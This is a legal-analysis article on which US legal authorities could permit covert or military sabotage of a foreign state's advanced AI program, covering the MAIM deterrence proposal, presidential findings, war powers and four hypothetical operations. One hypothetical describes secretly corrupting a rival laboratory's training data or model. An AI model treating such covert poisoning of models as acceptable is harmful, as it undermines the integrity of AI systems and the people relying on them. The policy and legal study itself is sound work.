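# Legal Authority for Covert or Military Action Against Foreign AI Programs

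## Who may order an attack, and four cases to test the law

Three bodies of law bear on whether the United States may sabotage or attack another country's effort to build advanced artificial intelligence. The Constitution divides the power to use force between Congress and the president. Federal statutes regulate secret operations and limit fighting that Congress has not approved. The United Nations Charter restricts the force that one state may use against another. The people who wrote these rules did not have AI laboratories in mind, so lawyers must reason from the nearest precedents, such as raids on nuclear sites, computer sabotage and the seizure of a foreign leader.

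Suppose a president learns that another state is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, and wants to stop it within days. Congress has not voted, and the president does not intend to ask. An intelligence agency could act in secret, under a statute that requires the president to sign a written determination called a finding. The armed forces could act without admitting it. The president could also order an open strike as commander in chief, rely on an old law in which Congress permitted force against some other enemy, or claim to be defending the country from attack. Each of these powers has different limits.

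### The proposal to sabotage rival AI programs

The best-known argument that states will want to attack foreign AI programs comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect every great power to try to stop a rival from racing toward superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival would either dominate everyone else or lose control of what it had built. Each side would therefore threaten to sabotage the other's project, and the threat would restrain both. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

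"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible attacks on a ladder of escalation. It starts with espionage and rises to covert sabotage of a model in training, open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them, physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The paper says that physical strikes are probably unnecessary and that it is not calling for attacks on anyone's AI facilities.

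This argument concerns what rivals have the means and motive to do, not what the law allows. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper predicts sabotage or recommends it. One of the three, apparently, replied beneath their article that the paper could have been clearer and that it does some of each: the vulnerability already exists, and states should work to preserve it. Either way, the threat deters only if someone can carry it out, which in the United States requires an official with the authority to give the order.

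*Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, criticizes MAIM on the grounds that sabotage would probably delay a program rather than end it. Developers could restore a copy of the model saved before the tampering, and a single attack is unlikely to reach all of the hardware. If that is right, a president who wanted to stop a program for good might have to attack it repeatedly, which would be much harder to defend legally as something less than war.

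### Congress, the president and their lawyers

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, to create and regulate the armed forces, and to grant or refuse money. Article II makes the president commander in chief and puts the president in charge of foreign relations. Since the founding, lawyers have read Article II to let a president repel a sudden attack without a vote in Congress. Presidents have also long ordered uses of force short of full war on their own authority, as the law professor Dakota Rudesill explains in *Presidential war power beyond its outer limits*. In principle, neither branch can fight a long war alone, because the president commands the troops and Congress funds them.

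The usual way of sorting disputes between the two branches comes from a case about steel mills. President Truman seized the mills during the Korean War to head off a strike, and in June 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against him. The opinion that lawyers still quote is the separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson treated presidential power as something that rises and falls with what Congress has done:

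- When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president has all the power of the office plus all that Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has been silent, the president has only the powers of the office, and acts in what Jackson called "a zone of twilight", where the two branches may share authority or nobody is sure who holds it.
- When the act goes against the will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb". The president keeps only what remains after subtracting whatever power Congress has over the subject.

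Unless an existing law covers the target, a president who attacks a foreign AI program starts in what Jackson called the "zone of twilight," where the president and Congress may share authority or its division is uncertain. Jackson thought that results there depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory, which helps a president who wants to act quickly. Both supporters and opponents of presidential power can quote him on military force. He wrote that nothing in the Constitution is plainer than that only Congress may declare war. But the case before him concerned domestic factories, and he also said he would give the president "the widest latitude" in commanding force against the outside world.

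Congress has difficulty reducing a president's power to its lowest ebb once fighting has started. The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, without a vote. In May the Senate agreed to bring forward a joint resolution to curtail the war, and on June 3 the House passed a concurrent resolution by 215 to 208. According to Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, neither settled much because the president can veto a joint resolution, and a concurrent resolution escapes the veto but lacks the force of law. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that the Senate rejected the House's measure on September 24, 49 to 50. Rudesill holds that a president's power also falls to its lowest ebb when unauthorized fighting outlasts the time limit in the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute, and that the statute generally prevails over the president's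 power when the two directly conflict.

Within the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) answers these questions. According to the department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page, OLC advises the president and every agency, usually on questions that are unusually complex or on which agencies disagree. It exercises the attorney general's power to give legal advice, which dates from 1789, and its *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) describes its core function as providing "controlling advice" to executive officials. OLC has its own test for using force without Congress. According to JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026), the action must serve important national interests, and its expected scope must stay below "war" in the constitutional sense. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's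 Theory of Constitutional War Powers* observes that neither Congress nor the courts have ever ratified that test or challenged it very hard.

The president can overrule OLC, but officials still want its approval to protect themselves from later prosecution. *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, published in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, explains that a Justice Department that prosecuted people for relying on an earlier administration's OLC opinion would make every OLC opinion worthless, including its own, so attorneys general do not do it lightly. A favorable opinion therefore protects an officer ordered to wreck a foreign data center better than the president's word does.

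OLC's opinion on the operation of January 3, 2026, in which US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, suggests that the office may not restrain a president much. Earlier opinions reached a conclusion, but on Just Security's reading, Elliot Gaiser, the head of the office, laid out the arguments in this one and left the conclusion to the president, who "likely could conclude" that the operation fell short of war. Two months later, the United States attacked Iran. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, judged that the attack pushed even the executive branch's own generous view of presidential power to its limits.

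Courts seldom decide these cases on the merits. A plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own, and under the political question doctrine judges leave some disputes to the elected branches. The Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act's constitutionality* recounts a 2000 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that more than 30 members of Congress lacked standing to sue President Clinton for ignoring the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution. At a discussion summarized in Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*, Anderson said that individual legislators almost certainly still lack standing, and named Congress as an institution, service members, states and even employers as other possible plaintiffs. Another panelist, Tess Bridgeman, thought the political question doctrine was a weak defense in the Iran case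 because the administration had conceded that hostilities began on February 28.

On the day of the Senate's 49–50 vote, the advocacy group NIAC Action asked a federal court in Washington to declare the Iran war unconstitutional, Hurowitz reported. In early December, the National Iranian American Council and eight Iranians who had lost relatives in the war were seeking the same ruling, according to Common Dreams' *In 'Pioneering' Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026). Even a win might do little for a future case about an attack on an AI program. The Iran war has lasted months and has many identifiable victims. A strike that ends in one night leaves a judge nothing to stop, and people harmed by a covert operation may not know it.

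Jack Goldsmith, who once ran OLC, is the most pessimistic. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, he wrote that no effective legal limits exist within the executive branch, that courts have never supplied any, and that only politics constrains a president. Rudesill is less pessimistic, noting that presidents have mostly complied with the War Powers Resolution. They disagree partly because Goldsmith is discussing who can enforce the rules, while Rudesill is discussing what the rules require. When the president has only days to act, though, Goldsmith's point matters more, because the only lawyers with time to object work for the president.

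### US law and international law

Whether the president may order an attack under US law is a separate question from whether the United States may carry it out under international law, though people often confuse the two. The Constitution and federal statutes allocate power among American officials. The UN Charter binds states and forbids them to use force against each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. An attack can therefore be legal under one body of law and illegal under the other. For example, Congress could authorize a strike that breaches the Charter, or the Security Council could approve an operation for which the president still needs a vote in Congress.

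The Venezuela opinion shows how easily domestic and international legal authority can be confused. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) summarized the opinion as finding the operation consistent with both domestic and international law. Just Security's reading is that Gaiser set the UN Charter aside as not binding on the president in this case, and also undercut any claim of self-defense. That reading fits a passage that KEYT, a California television station, quoted from the opinion: "What does define the President's authority to order Absolute Resolve is the Constitution." The passage answers the question of domestic authority but does not explain why the United States was entitled to attack Venezuela under international law.

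Different offices often handle the domestic and international legal questions, and on different timetables. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, made the administration's fullest international-law case for the Iran war on April 21, 2026, almost two months after the war began, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*. The two questions sometimes overlap. When OLC approved the air campaign in Libya in 2011, it cited a Security Council resolution to help show that the president could act without Congress. For AI programs, the most disputed question is whether a rival's pursuit of AI dominance could itself count as an attack that permits a response under international law.

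### Four cases

Four hypothetical operations show the limits of each power. In all four, the president acts without asking Congress, the United States is not already at war with the target state, and the purpose is to stop or delay a program that US intelligence believes is close to AGI.

**Case 1** is hidden corruption. US operatives tamper with the training data or the model itself inside a rival state's leading laboratory. Nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt, but the laboratory ends up with a worse model and may never learn why. The rules for approving the operation and telling Congress about it depend on whether an intelligence agency or the military carries it out.

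**Case 2** is a cyber operation that damages the power or cooling equipment of the rival's largest AI data center and stops it for weeks. No soldier crosses a border, but machinery breaks, as it did when the Stuxnet worm destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The rival will notice, though it may struggle to prove who did it. The case tests whether the law classifies an attack by the weapon used or the damage done. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a rival could take the same view.

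In **Case 3**, US missiles destroy that data center in a single night, on the soil of a state with nuclear weapons. This is undeniably force, and people probably die. The operation is short, so the legal argument depends on what might follow. Rudesill examined a similar problem, a US strike on Russian forces to punish a nuclear attack on Ukraine, and concluded that no president may alone start an optional war with a nuclear peer. A data center is a weaker provocation than a nuclear detonation, so by his reasoning Case 3 should be even harder to justify.

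**Case 4** is also a single night of missile strikes, but the rival's data center is in a weaker third state that has no nuclear weapons. Escalation is less likely, though the rival may still retaliate for the loss of its property. The lower risk matters a great deal to OLC. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* notes that, even on OLC's view, force against another state more readily amounts to war when escalation is likely. But international law protects weak and strong states equally. The missiles would land in a state that has not agreed to the strike and may have done nothing except supply land and electricity. If it did agree, much of the objection under international law would disappear.

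## Covert action and the presidential finding

Case 1, secretly corrupting a rival laboratory's model, is close to the operations Congress had in mind when it wrote the rules for covert action. Under those rules, the president must approve the operation personally and in writing, and must tell at least a few members of Congress. The rules don't limit how much damage an operation may do, so lawyers have to look for that limit elsewhere.

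### What counts as covert action

Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines covert action as U.S. government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".

Under the statutory definition, covert action must be an activity of the US government. People associate this work with the CIA, but the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) points out that the definition also lets the Defense Department and other agencies conduct it. An American AI company that sabotaged a foreign competitor on its own initiative would fall outside the statute, and no finding would protect its employees from prosecution.

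An operation counts as covert action only if its purpose is to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad. A laboratory close to AGI matters to its country's economy and armed forces, so an attempt to make its model worse easily meets this requirement, even if the attempt fails.

The government must also intend to hide its role, though it need not hide the event. Cases 1 and 2 are therefore both covert action if an intelligence agency does the work, even though the rival in Case 2 will see the damage. Because the test is the government's intent, a later leak does not change the legal category.

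The need for secrecy is hard to reconcile with MAIM, since a threat of sabotage deters only a rival who knows where the sabotage would come from. The definition of covert action refers to public acknowledgment, so a president could perhaps warn the rival in private and still treat the operation as covert, but not if the president planned to announce it publicly.

Congress exempted four groups of activities from the covert action rules. The first is activity whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, security and administrative work. The second is traditional diplomatic or military activity and routine support for it. A diplomat who quietly presses a government to cancel a data center therefore needs no finding, and a sabotage operation can also fall outside the rules if the armed forces carry it out in the right setting. The third is traditional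 law enforcement by US law enforcement agencies, which would cover a joint arrest of chip smugglers overseas. The fourth is routine support for other agencies' open activities abroad.

### Spying on a laboratory and corrupting its model

An intelligence agency that reads a foreign laboratory's email or copies its research plans is acquiring intelligence, so the president does not have to sign a finding. The agency must still report significant activities to the congressional intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's list of reportable activities includes new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones and operations likely to have a major effect on foreign policy. Agencies generally have 14 days to notify the committees after deciding that an activity is reportable.

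No exemption covers the CIA when it tampers with the laboratory's training data, which yields no information and is meant to leave the rival with a worse model. *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute* (Brecher, 2012) uses a definition of cyberattack that includes deliberately altering, deceiving or degrading a computer system as well as destroying it. Tampering that leaves a model running but reasoning badly would fit. So the legal difference between spying and sabotage is mainly who must approve. *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law* (Chesney, 2013) notes that the intelligence committees are entitled to hear about either one, but only covert action needs the president's signature.

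The same break-in can serve both collection and sabotage. An operator with access to a training cluster can copy files and later alter them. Chesney pointed out that the "primary purpose" test assumes someone can identify an operation's main purpose, and that Congress gave no guidance on when to make that judgment. Code that seems to be for collection when an agency installs it may turn out months later to be for destruction. Williams (2012) argued that because the line is so hard to draw, it is prudent to treat more network intrusions as covert action from the start.

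An agency that enters a foreign AI laboratory's network to learn how far along its program is may stay there without a presidential finding. If the agency enters to corrupt the next training run, its lawyers would be taking a risk by waiting until just before the sabotage to ask for a finding.

### What the president signs, and who hears about it

A finding records the president's determination that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In Case 1 the objective might be to keep a rival from reaching AGI first, and nobody outside the executive branch has to agree with it. The finding must name each agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether the president expects outsiders, such as an allied intelligence service, to take part. The president must also have a separate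 written plan for responding if that type of operation is leaked.

A finding may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. Breaking into computers is ordinarily a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the act exempts lawfully authorized work by US intelligence agencies, so it does not by itself prohibit Case 1. Congress also banned covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. US operatives therefore could not plant propaganda in the target laboratory's models to sway American users. The ban depends on intent, so it would not cover unintended harm to an American company from the corrupted model.

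The finding must be in writing before the operation starts, unless the United States has to act immediately and there is no time to prepare one. In that case someone must record the president's decision in writing as it is made, and the president must turn that record into a written finding as soon as possible and within 48 hours. Apart from that grace period, a finding cannot approve anything that has already happened.

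The president must then report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approval and before the operation begins. Congress allowed two departures from this rule:

- In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee and the party leaders of both chambers. They are known as the Gang of Eight. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction and must tell the other committee members that a finding exists, with a general description. Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to both full committees or explain again why not.
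- The president may tell nobody in advance. The committees must then receive a full account "in a timely fashion", with reasons for the delay.

Congress never defined "timely". In December 1986 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the same word in an earlier law left the timing of notice almost entirely to the president's discretion. In an October 1989 letter to the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, President George H. W. Bush wrote that in the rare cases where he did not give notice beforehand, he expected to give it within a few days, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. With a delay of a few days, Congress might not learn of a week-long operation until it was nearly over.

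After a covert action begins, the president must still notify Congress in writing of any significant change to it and of any significant new undertaking under an existing finding. In judging significance, the president must consider, among other things, whether lives are at risk and whether exposure would foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations.

Spending rules provide another check. No agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding. The CIA may then use only money that Congress authorized for such activity or, with notice to the appropriate committees, money from its contingency reserve or money moved from something less urgent. It may not spend money on an activity for which Congress has refused funds. A president who wants to delay telling Congress can therefore do so more easily if the agency's existing budget already covers the operation.

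### Case 1, hour by hour

Suppose analysts warn the president that a rival laboratory will begin its decisive training run within days. The CIA has been spying inside the laboratory's network for a year and could alter the training data. The table shows the ordinary and emergency routes. Only the 48-hour and 180-day limits come from the statute, and the other times are illustrative.

| Time | Ordinary route | Emergency route |
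|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The warning arrives. Spying continues without a finding. | The same. |
| Hour 2 | CIA officers draft the finding and lawyers review it. | The president decides orally and an aide writes the decision down. The president tells the eight leaders, or withholds notice. Operators may start. |
| Hour 12 | The president signs. The CIA may now spend money on the sabotage. | Operators continue. |
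| Hour 13 | The intelligence committees or the eight leaders receive the finding in writing. | Officials turn the record into a formal finding. |
| Hour 14 | Operators may start altering the data. | Operators continue. |
| Hour 50 | No deadline applies. | The written finding must exist by now, 48 hours after the decision. |
| Days later | The president reports any significant change. | If the president withheld notice, the committees must get a full account and the reasons "in a timely fashion". |
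| Day 180 | If only the eight leaders know, the president opens the finding to the full committees or renews the reasons. | The same. |

If an eager operator had altered a file at hour 1, before the president decided, no later finding could make that act lawful.

The legal steps could be completed in an afternoon, but gaining access to the target takes far longer. The idea of sabotaging Iran's centrifuges arose in 2006, and the first attacks came in 2008. A president who first hears of the problem during the last week of a rival's training run can sign a valid finding and have no means of carrying it out. Agencies that want the option ready would press for approval well before any crisis, perhaps through a finding that takes effect only if a specified event occurs.

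Legal review inside the government can also take months, although no statute requires it and a president may skip it. According to *White House blew past legal concerns in deadly strikes on drug boats*, a Washington Post account in the Daily Herald, lawyers from the CIA, the Justice, State and Defense departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence typically review a proposed finding. The National Security Council's legal adviser usually oversees a further joint review by all the agencies.

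### Why Congress hears but cannot veto

For its first quarter century, the CIA conducted covert action under the fifth function listed for it in the National Security Act of 1947, a loosely worded provision that let it perform other intelligence-related tasks as directed. Officials came to treat this provision as authority for covert action, "whether intended or not", according to *The Rise of the “Fifth Fight” in Cyberspace* (2021). In 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, the first law to provide for congressional oversight of covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) traces this change to disclosures about the CIA's secret war in Laos and its surveillance of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. A permanent Senate intelligence committee followed in 1976 and a House committee in 1977, according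 to a paper published by the Federalist Society.

The Iran-Contra affair exposed gaps in the finding requirement. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a finding meant to retroactively approve the CIA's help with a missile shipment the month before. He signed another on January 17, 1986, and did not tell the intelligence committees. Several months later, with the Senate committee still uninformed, its leaders and the director of central intelligence signed an agreement promising the committee advance notice whenever an operation first supplied significant military equipment (Congressional Research Service 2006).

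Congress replaced that informal arrangement with the present statute on August 14, 1991. The ban on retroactive findings and the requirement to put every finding in writing are direct responses to the conduct of 1985. In 2010 Congress added the 180-day limit on keeping a finding to the eight leaders and gave the committees a right to ask for the legal basis of an operation. The latest amendment listed in the official text, from December 2023, corrected one word.

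None of these laws gave the committees a veto, and under a neighboring section of the U.S. Code, an intelligence operation may start without their approval. Congress could hardly have given them a veto after 1983, when the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can bind the executive only by passing a law and presenting it to the president. Members who object to a finding can ask questions, argue with the president in private, or try to pass legislation.

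Congress has sometimes succeeded in limiting covert action through legislation. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* recounts how Edward Boland, who chaired the House committee, backed limits on the Contra program after newspapers had reported it, and how Congress cut off the money in 1984. Some years later, Congress attached conditions to CIA aid for rebels in Angola. The same article lists many failures, including a weak investigation of Iran-Contra. Both successes concerned wars that lasted for years. If a CIA team corrupts a model over a weekend, a law that cuts off the money a year later may stop a second attempt, but the model will already be damaged.

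### How much a finding can carry

Section 3093 restricts the president, who "may not authorize" covert action without a finding, so it is a weak basis for a new power to attack anyone. That power has to come from the Constitution or another statute. Chesney traced the CIA's authority to the 1947 clause, decades of executive practice, Congress's acceptance of that practice, and the oversight laws that presupposed it.

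The text does suggest that Congress expected some covert action to be dangerous. It lists "significant risk of loss of life" among the factors that make a new undertaking significant, which would be a strange thing to list if lethal covert action were forbidden. Past practice also suggests that lethal covert action is allowed. The BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action* describes findings that authorized arms for Afghan guerrillas in 1979, aid to the Contras, and drone strikes on militants. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA paramilitary officer, told the BBC that there "really isn't any limitations" on what a finding can contain, and that a president can rewrite any executive orders that restrict the agency.

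Mulroy overstated what a finding can do. A finding may not authorize a violation of the Constitution, so it cannot replace congressional approval when the Constitution requires that approval. This holds for an operation large or dangerous enough to count as war, even if the operation is kept secret. Chesney thought that, on the executive branch's view, few if any cyber operations would count as war, even ones with physical effects like Stuxnet. But he considered it risky to rely on that view alone and advised presidents to invoke self-defense as well where the facts allowed.

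It is less clear whether a finding can authorize action that violates a treaty. Congress barred findings from authorizing action that would violate the Constitution or a US statute but did not mention treaties, although the UN Charter, the treaty most likely to forbid sabotage, was already more than forty years old. This could mean that Congress intended to let presidents break international law in secret. Chesney found nothing in the statute or its legislative history that expressly permitted this, but he conceded that the omission was conspicuous and that the executive branch might read it that way. In a 2012 speech, Stephen Preston, then the CIA's general counsel, said that the agency must comply with US law and that international law "principles" may apply as well. Some listeners concluded that the agency did not consider itself bound by international law.

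Chesney cites a Washington Post report that the Office of Legal Counsel drafted an opinion in 2010 on cyber operations outside war zones. The draft concluded that the United States would need permission from any country whose servers or networks an operation might affect. It is unclear whether the draft covered covert action. If it did, Case 1 could require the consent of every country through which the operators route their attack, which would make the operation hard to keep secret.

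The broadest finding on public record is a Memorandum of Notification issued six days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 7*, presidents often use such memoranda to authorize significant actions under an existing finding. An account of the drafting reproduced on the blog emptywheel says that CIA Director George Tenet wanted access to every covert instrument, including deadly force, and presented the document as a change to a counterterrorism finding that Reagan had signed in 1986. John Rizzo, a CIA lawyer, told PBS that he had never seen an authorization so aggressive in scope and remembered nobody expressing reservations in the meetings he attended.

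By contrast, Rizzo wrote in his memoir, in pages published by the ACLU (2015), that President Clinton's 1998 and 1999 memoranda on Osama bin Laden were full of conditions and might or might not have allowed the CIA to kill him. Officials also came to use the 2001 document more broadly. Congressional Digest's *Inside the CIA Detention Program* (2021) quotes the document's authority to "capture and detain" people who posed a continuing threat of serious violence, and a declassified briefing paper, The Torture Database's *Approved Interogation Program*, shows officials treating that authority as the basis for a secret interrogation program.

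The episode shows the risk of drafting an AI finding loosely. If a finding authorized officials to "delay" a rival's program, they might start by corrupting its data and later read the finding to cover damaging its machinery. The 2001 finding also had advantages that an AI finding would lack. It followed attacks that killed thousands of people, and within days Congress authorized military force against those responsible.

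The closest precedent for sabotaging another country's technology program is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints parts of the New York Times report that gave an inside account of the operation. American and Israeli teams first inserted code to map the plant's control computers, then tested a worm on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003, which were the type Iran used. Inside Natanz, the worm sped up and slowed down the centrifuges until they broke, while sending the control room signals that all was well. The planners expected the Iranians to blame bad parts or incompetent engineers, and for a while the Iranians were baffled.

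In 2010 the Stuxnet worm escaped and spread around the world. President Obama ordered the attacks to continue, and the Times's sources said that a later version disabled nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group, dated the loss differently, finding that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. It called Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. The United States had not admitted its role when the Times published its report.

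Defense Secretary Robert Gates insisted on moving the program from military command to the intelligence agencies, according to a passage in the reporter David Sanger's book that Chesney highlighted. Obama therefore had to review and renew findings that let the United States attack the nuclear infrastructure of a country with which it was not at war. Two presidents thus apparently accepted that findings could support the physical destruction of another state's equipment without a vote in Congress. This strongly supports Case 1 and fairly strongly supports Case 2, at least under domestic law. But no court reviewed this use of findings, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Whether the sabotage was a use of force under the UN Charter is a separate question that valid findings would not settle.

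On October 15, 2025, President Trump told reporters that he had authorized CIA operations in Venezuela, citing drugs and the release of prisoners into the United States (Michigan Public, *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*, 2025). Presidents almost never confirm covert operations. According to the Daily Herald, people familiar with the finding described it as broad and said it allowed lethal force.

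The finding had taken months to produce. In the spring, White House officials wanted the CIA to kill drug traffickers, and lawyers at the agency and elsewhere asked how that could be lawful when the traffickers were not trying to attack Americans. The administration turned to the military instead. Over the following months, the National Security Council lost its entire full-time legal staff, and in late September the CIA's director made his own deputy the agency's acting general counsel. The deputy supported the proposal, and Trump signed the finding in October. The lawyers had slowed the process but had no formal power to stop it, and the president's appointees got around them by changing the personnel.

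On December 24, 2025, a CIA drone hit a dock in Venezuela that officials linked to a criminal gang. An official told The Intercept (2025) that the dock was empty and no one died. Michigan Public's *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025), an Associated Press report, suggested that Trump might have chosen the CIA because lawmakers would scrutinize its strike less than a military one. Trump later talked about the strike on the radio but would not tell reporters who had carried it out. The capture of Maduro ten days after the strike was an open military operation, and the administration defended it with an OLC opinion on the president's own constitutional power.

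The dock strike makes it easier to imagine a version of Case 4 in which a CIA drone hits a data center in a weak third state and Washington refuses to comment. A finding could cover that attack if the president truly meant to hide the American role and the attack stayed below the level of war. A finding would help much less in Case 3, because a missile barrage on a nuclear power's territory would be hard to hide, and a president who did not intend to hide it could not call it covert action. Even a hidden strike would run into the constitutional limit, because a nuclear rival might retaliate before anyone established who was responsible.

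No publicly reported finding targets a foreign AI program, but findings are classified, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none exists. The closest reported authority is a 2018 finding on cyber operations. Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack* (2020), written by the lead reporter on the Yahoo News investigation that revealed the finding, says it gave the CIA much more freedom to conduct disruptive cyber operations without going to the National Security Council each time. Former officials said that it named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and allowed the CIA to degrade or destroy an adversary's infrastructure. Approvals that had taken months or years under Obama could now take weeks.

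If that finding is still in force, the CIA might not need a new one to corrupt a Chinese laboratory's model or shut down its data center. Later presidents may have narrowed or withdrawn it. Even if they did not, the president would probably have to send Congress a new written notice, because an attack on China's leading AI laboratory would foreseeably do serious damage to US-China relations if exposed.

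## Unacknowledged military operations and approvals given in advance

Both the CIA and Cyber Command, the military organization that conducts offensive cyber operations, could sabotage a rival's AI program by corrupting a model or shutting down a data center. If Cyber Command did it, the president might not have to sign a finding, and the intelligence committees might not be told. This would be an unacknowledged military operation. The government hides its role, as in a covert action, but different rules apply because a military commander is in charge.

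Lawyers call the two sets of rules Title 10 and Title 50, after the parts of the U.S. Code that contain most of the law on the armed forces and on intelligence. The names are slightly misleading because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, military operations also rest on the president's constitutional powers, and the secretary of defense controls several intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces.

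### The exception for traditional military activities

The covert action statute exempts "traditional military activities" but does not define them. The people who negotiated the exception intended a different test from the comparison with past military practice that the word "traditional" suggests. That comparison would make cyber sabotage hard to fit in. Chesney's *Military Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (2012) reconstructs how the negotiators arrived at their test.

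In 1990 the Senate intelligence committee proposed that military operations the United States did not acknowledge could never qualify for the exception for traditional military activities. As Chesney noted, this made the exception redundant, because the definition of covert action already excluded operations the government meant to acknowledge. Defense officials feared that the bill would treat deception operations, peacetime psychological operations and preparation for possible missions as covert action. House and Senate negotiators then agreed to exempt a secret military operation that accompanied or immediately preceded an open one. President George H. W. Bush vetoed that bill, mostly for other reasons. Talks resumed in early 1991, during the Gulf War, and the Pentagon pressed for more freedom to conduct preparatory operations before a conflict.

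The negotiators recorded their final bargain in a conference report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991). In the passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, an activity has to meet three conditions:

- Military personnel carry it out under the direction and control of a US military commander.
- It precedes and relates to hostilities involving US forces that are either under way or "anticipated". On Chesney's reading, hostilities are anticipated once the president or the secretary of defense has approved both the activity and operational planning for the hostilities.
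- The US role in the overall operation is apparent, or the government will acknowledge it publicly.

The government may keep one part of an operation secret forever, as long as the larger operation is open. For example, divers may secretly map a harbor before an announced landing without a presidential finding.

The requirement that hostilities be anticipated is easier to meet than it sounds. The military plans for many conflicts that will probably never happen, often years ahead, and it very likely has a plan for war with each nuclear-armed rival. A commander could therefore connect almost any secret operation against such a state to some plan. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon described secret activities as preparation for military operations wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist", and it made a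 similar complaint in 2016. In return for this latitude, Congress got a requirement that the president or the secretary of defense approve any such operation outside open hostilities, so a regional commander cannot order one alone.

The public acknowledgment requirement is harder to meet for an isolated act of sabotage. If Cyber Command wrecks a data center and no open operation ever follows, the government has no larger operation to acknowledge. Chesney treated this requirement as part of the hostilities requirement, so planning for an open war would be enough even if the war never came. He thought Stuxnet would have qualified if the military had run it. A stricter reading would require the secret act to support an open operation that the government actually expects to conduct.

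The stricter reading fits the negotiators' words better, but officials may not follow it. The test appears in a committee report, not in the statute, and Chesney doubted that all officials knew of it or accepted it. When Bush signed the law, he implied that he would decide for himself which military activities were covert actions, and the question will rarely reach a judge.

### One operation, two possible commanders

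The legal requirements therefore depend largely on who commands the operation. Wall (2011) argued in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* that an operation ordered by the secretary of defense and carried out under military command is a military operation, not an intelligence activity. Stuxnet needed findings once it moved to intelligence command, although the worm and its target stayed the same.

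A president can choose the covert action route even for an operation under military command. The best-known example is the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, has described it as a covert action that a military chain of command carried out. In the reverse arrangement, Air Force personnel flew the CIA's drones over Pakistan under CIA command, according to press accounts that Chesney cites.

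The overlap is greatest in cyber operations. When Chesney wrote in 2012, the National Security Agency and Cyber Command shared a headquarters, a chief and some of their staff, and many of those people were trained to keep their two roles separate. In Case 2, the same person might type the same commands under either set of rules.

| | Covert action | Unacknowledged military operation |
|---|---|---|
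| Approval | The president, in a signed finding | The president or the secretary of defense. During open hostilities a lower commander may be enough. |
| Review by other departments | Usual | Depends on presidential directives |
| Notice to Congress | Normally before the operation starts | Normally afterward, within 48 hours for a sensitive cyber operation |
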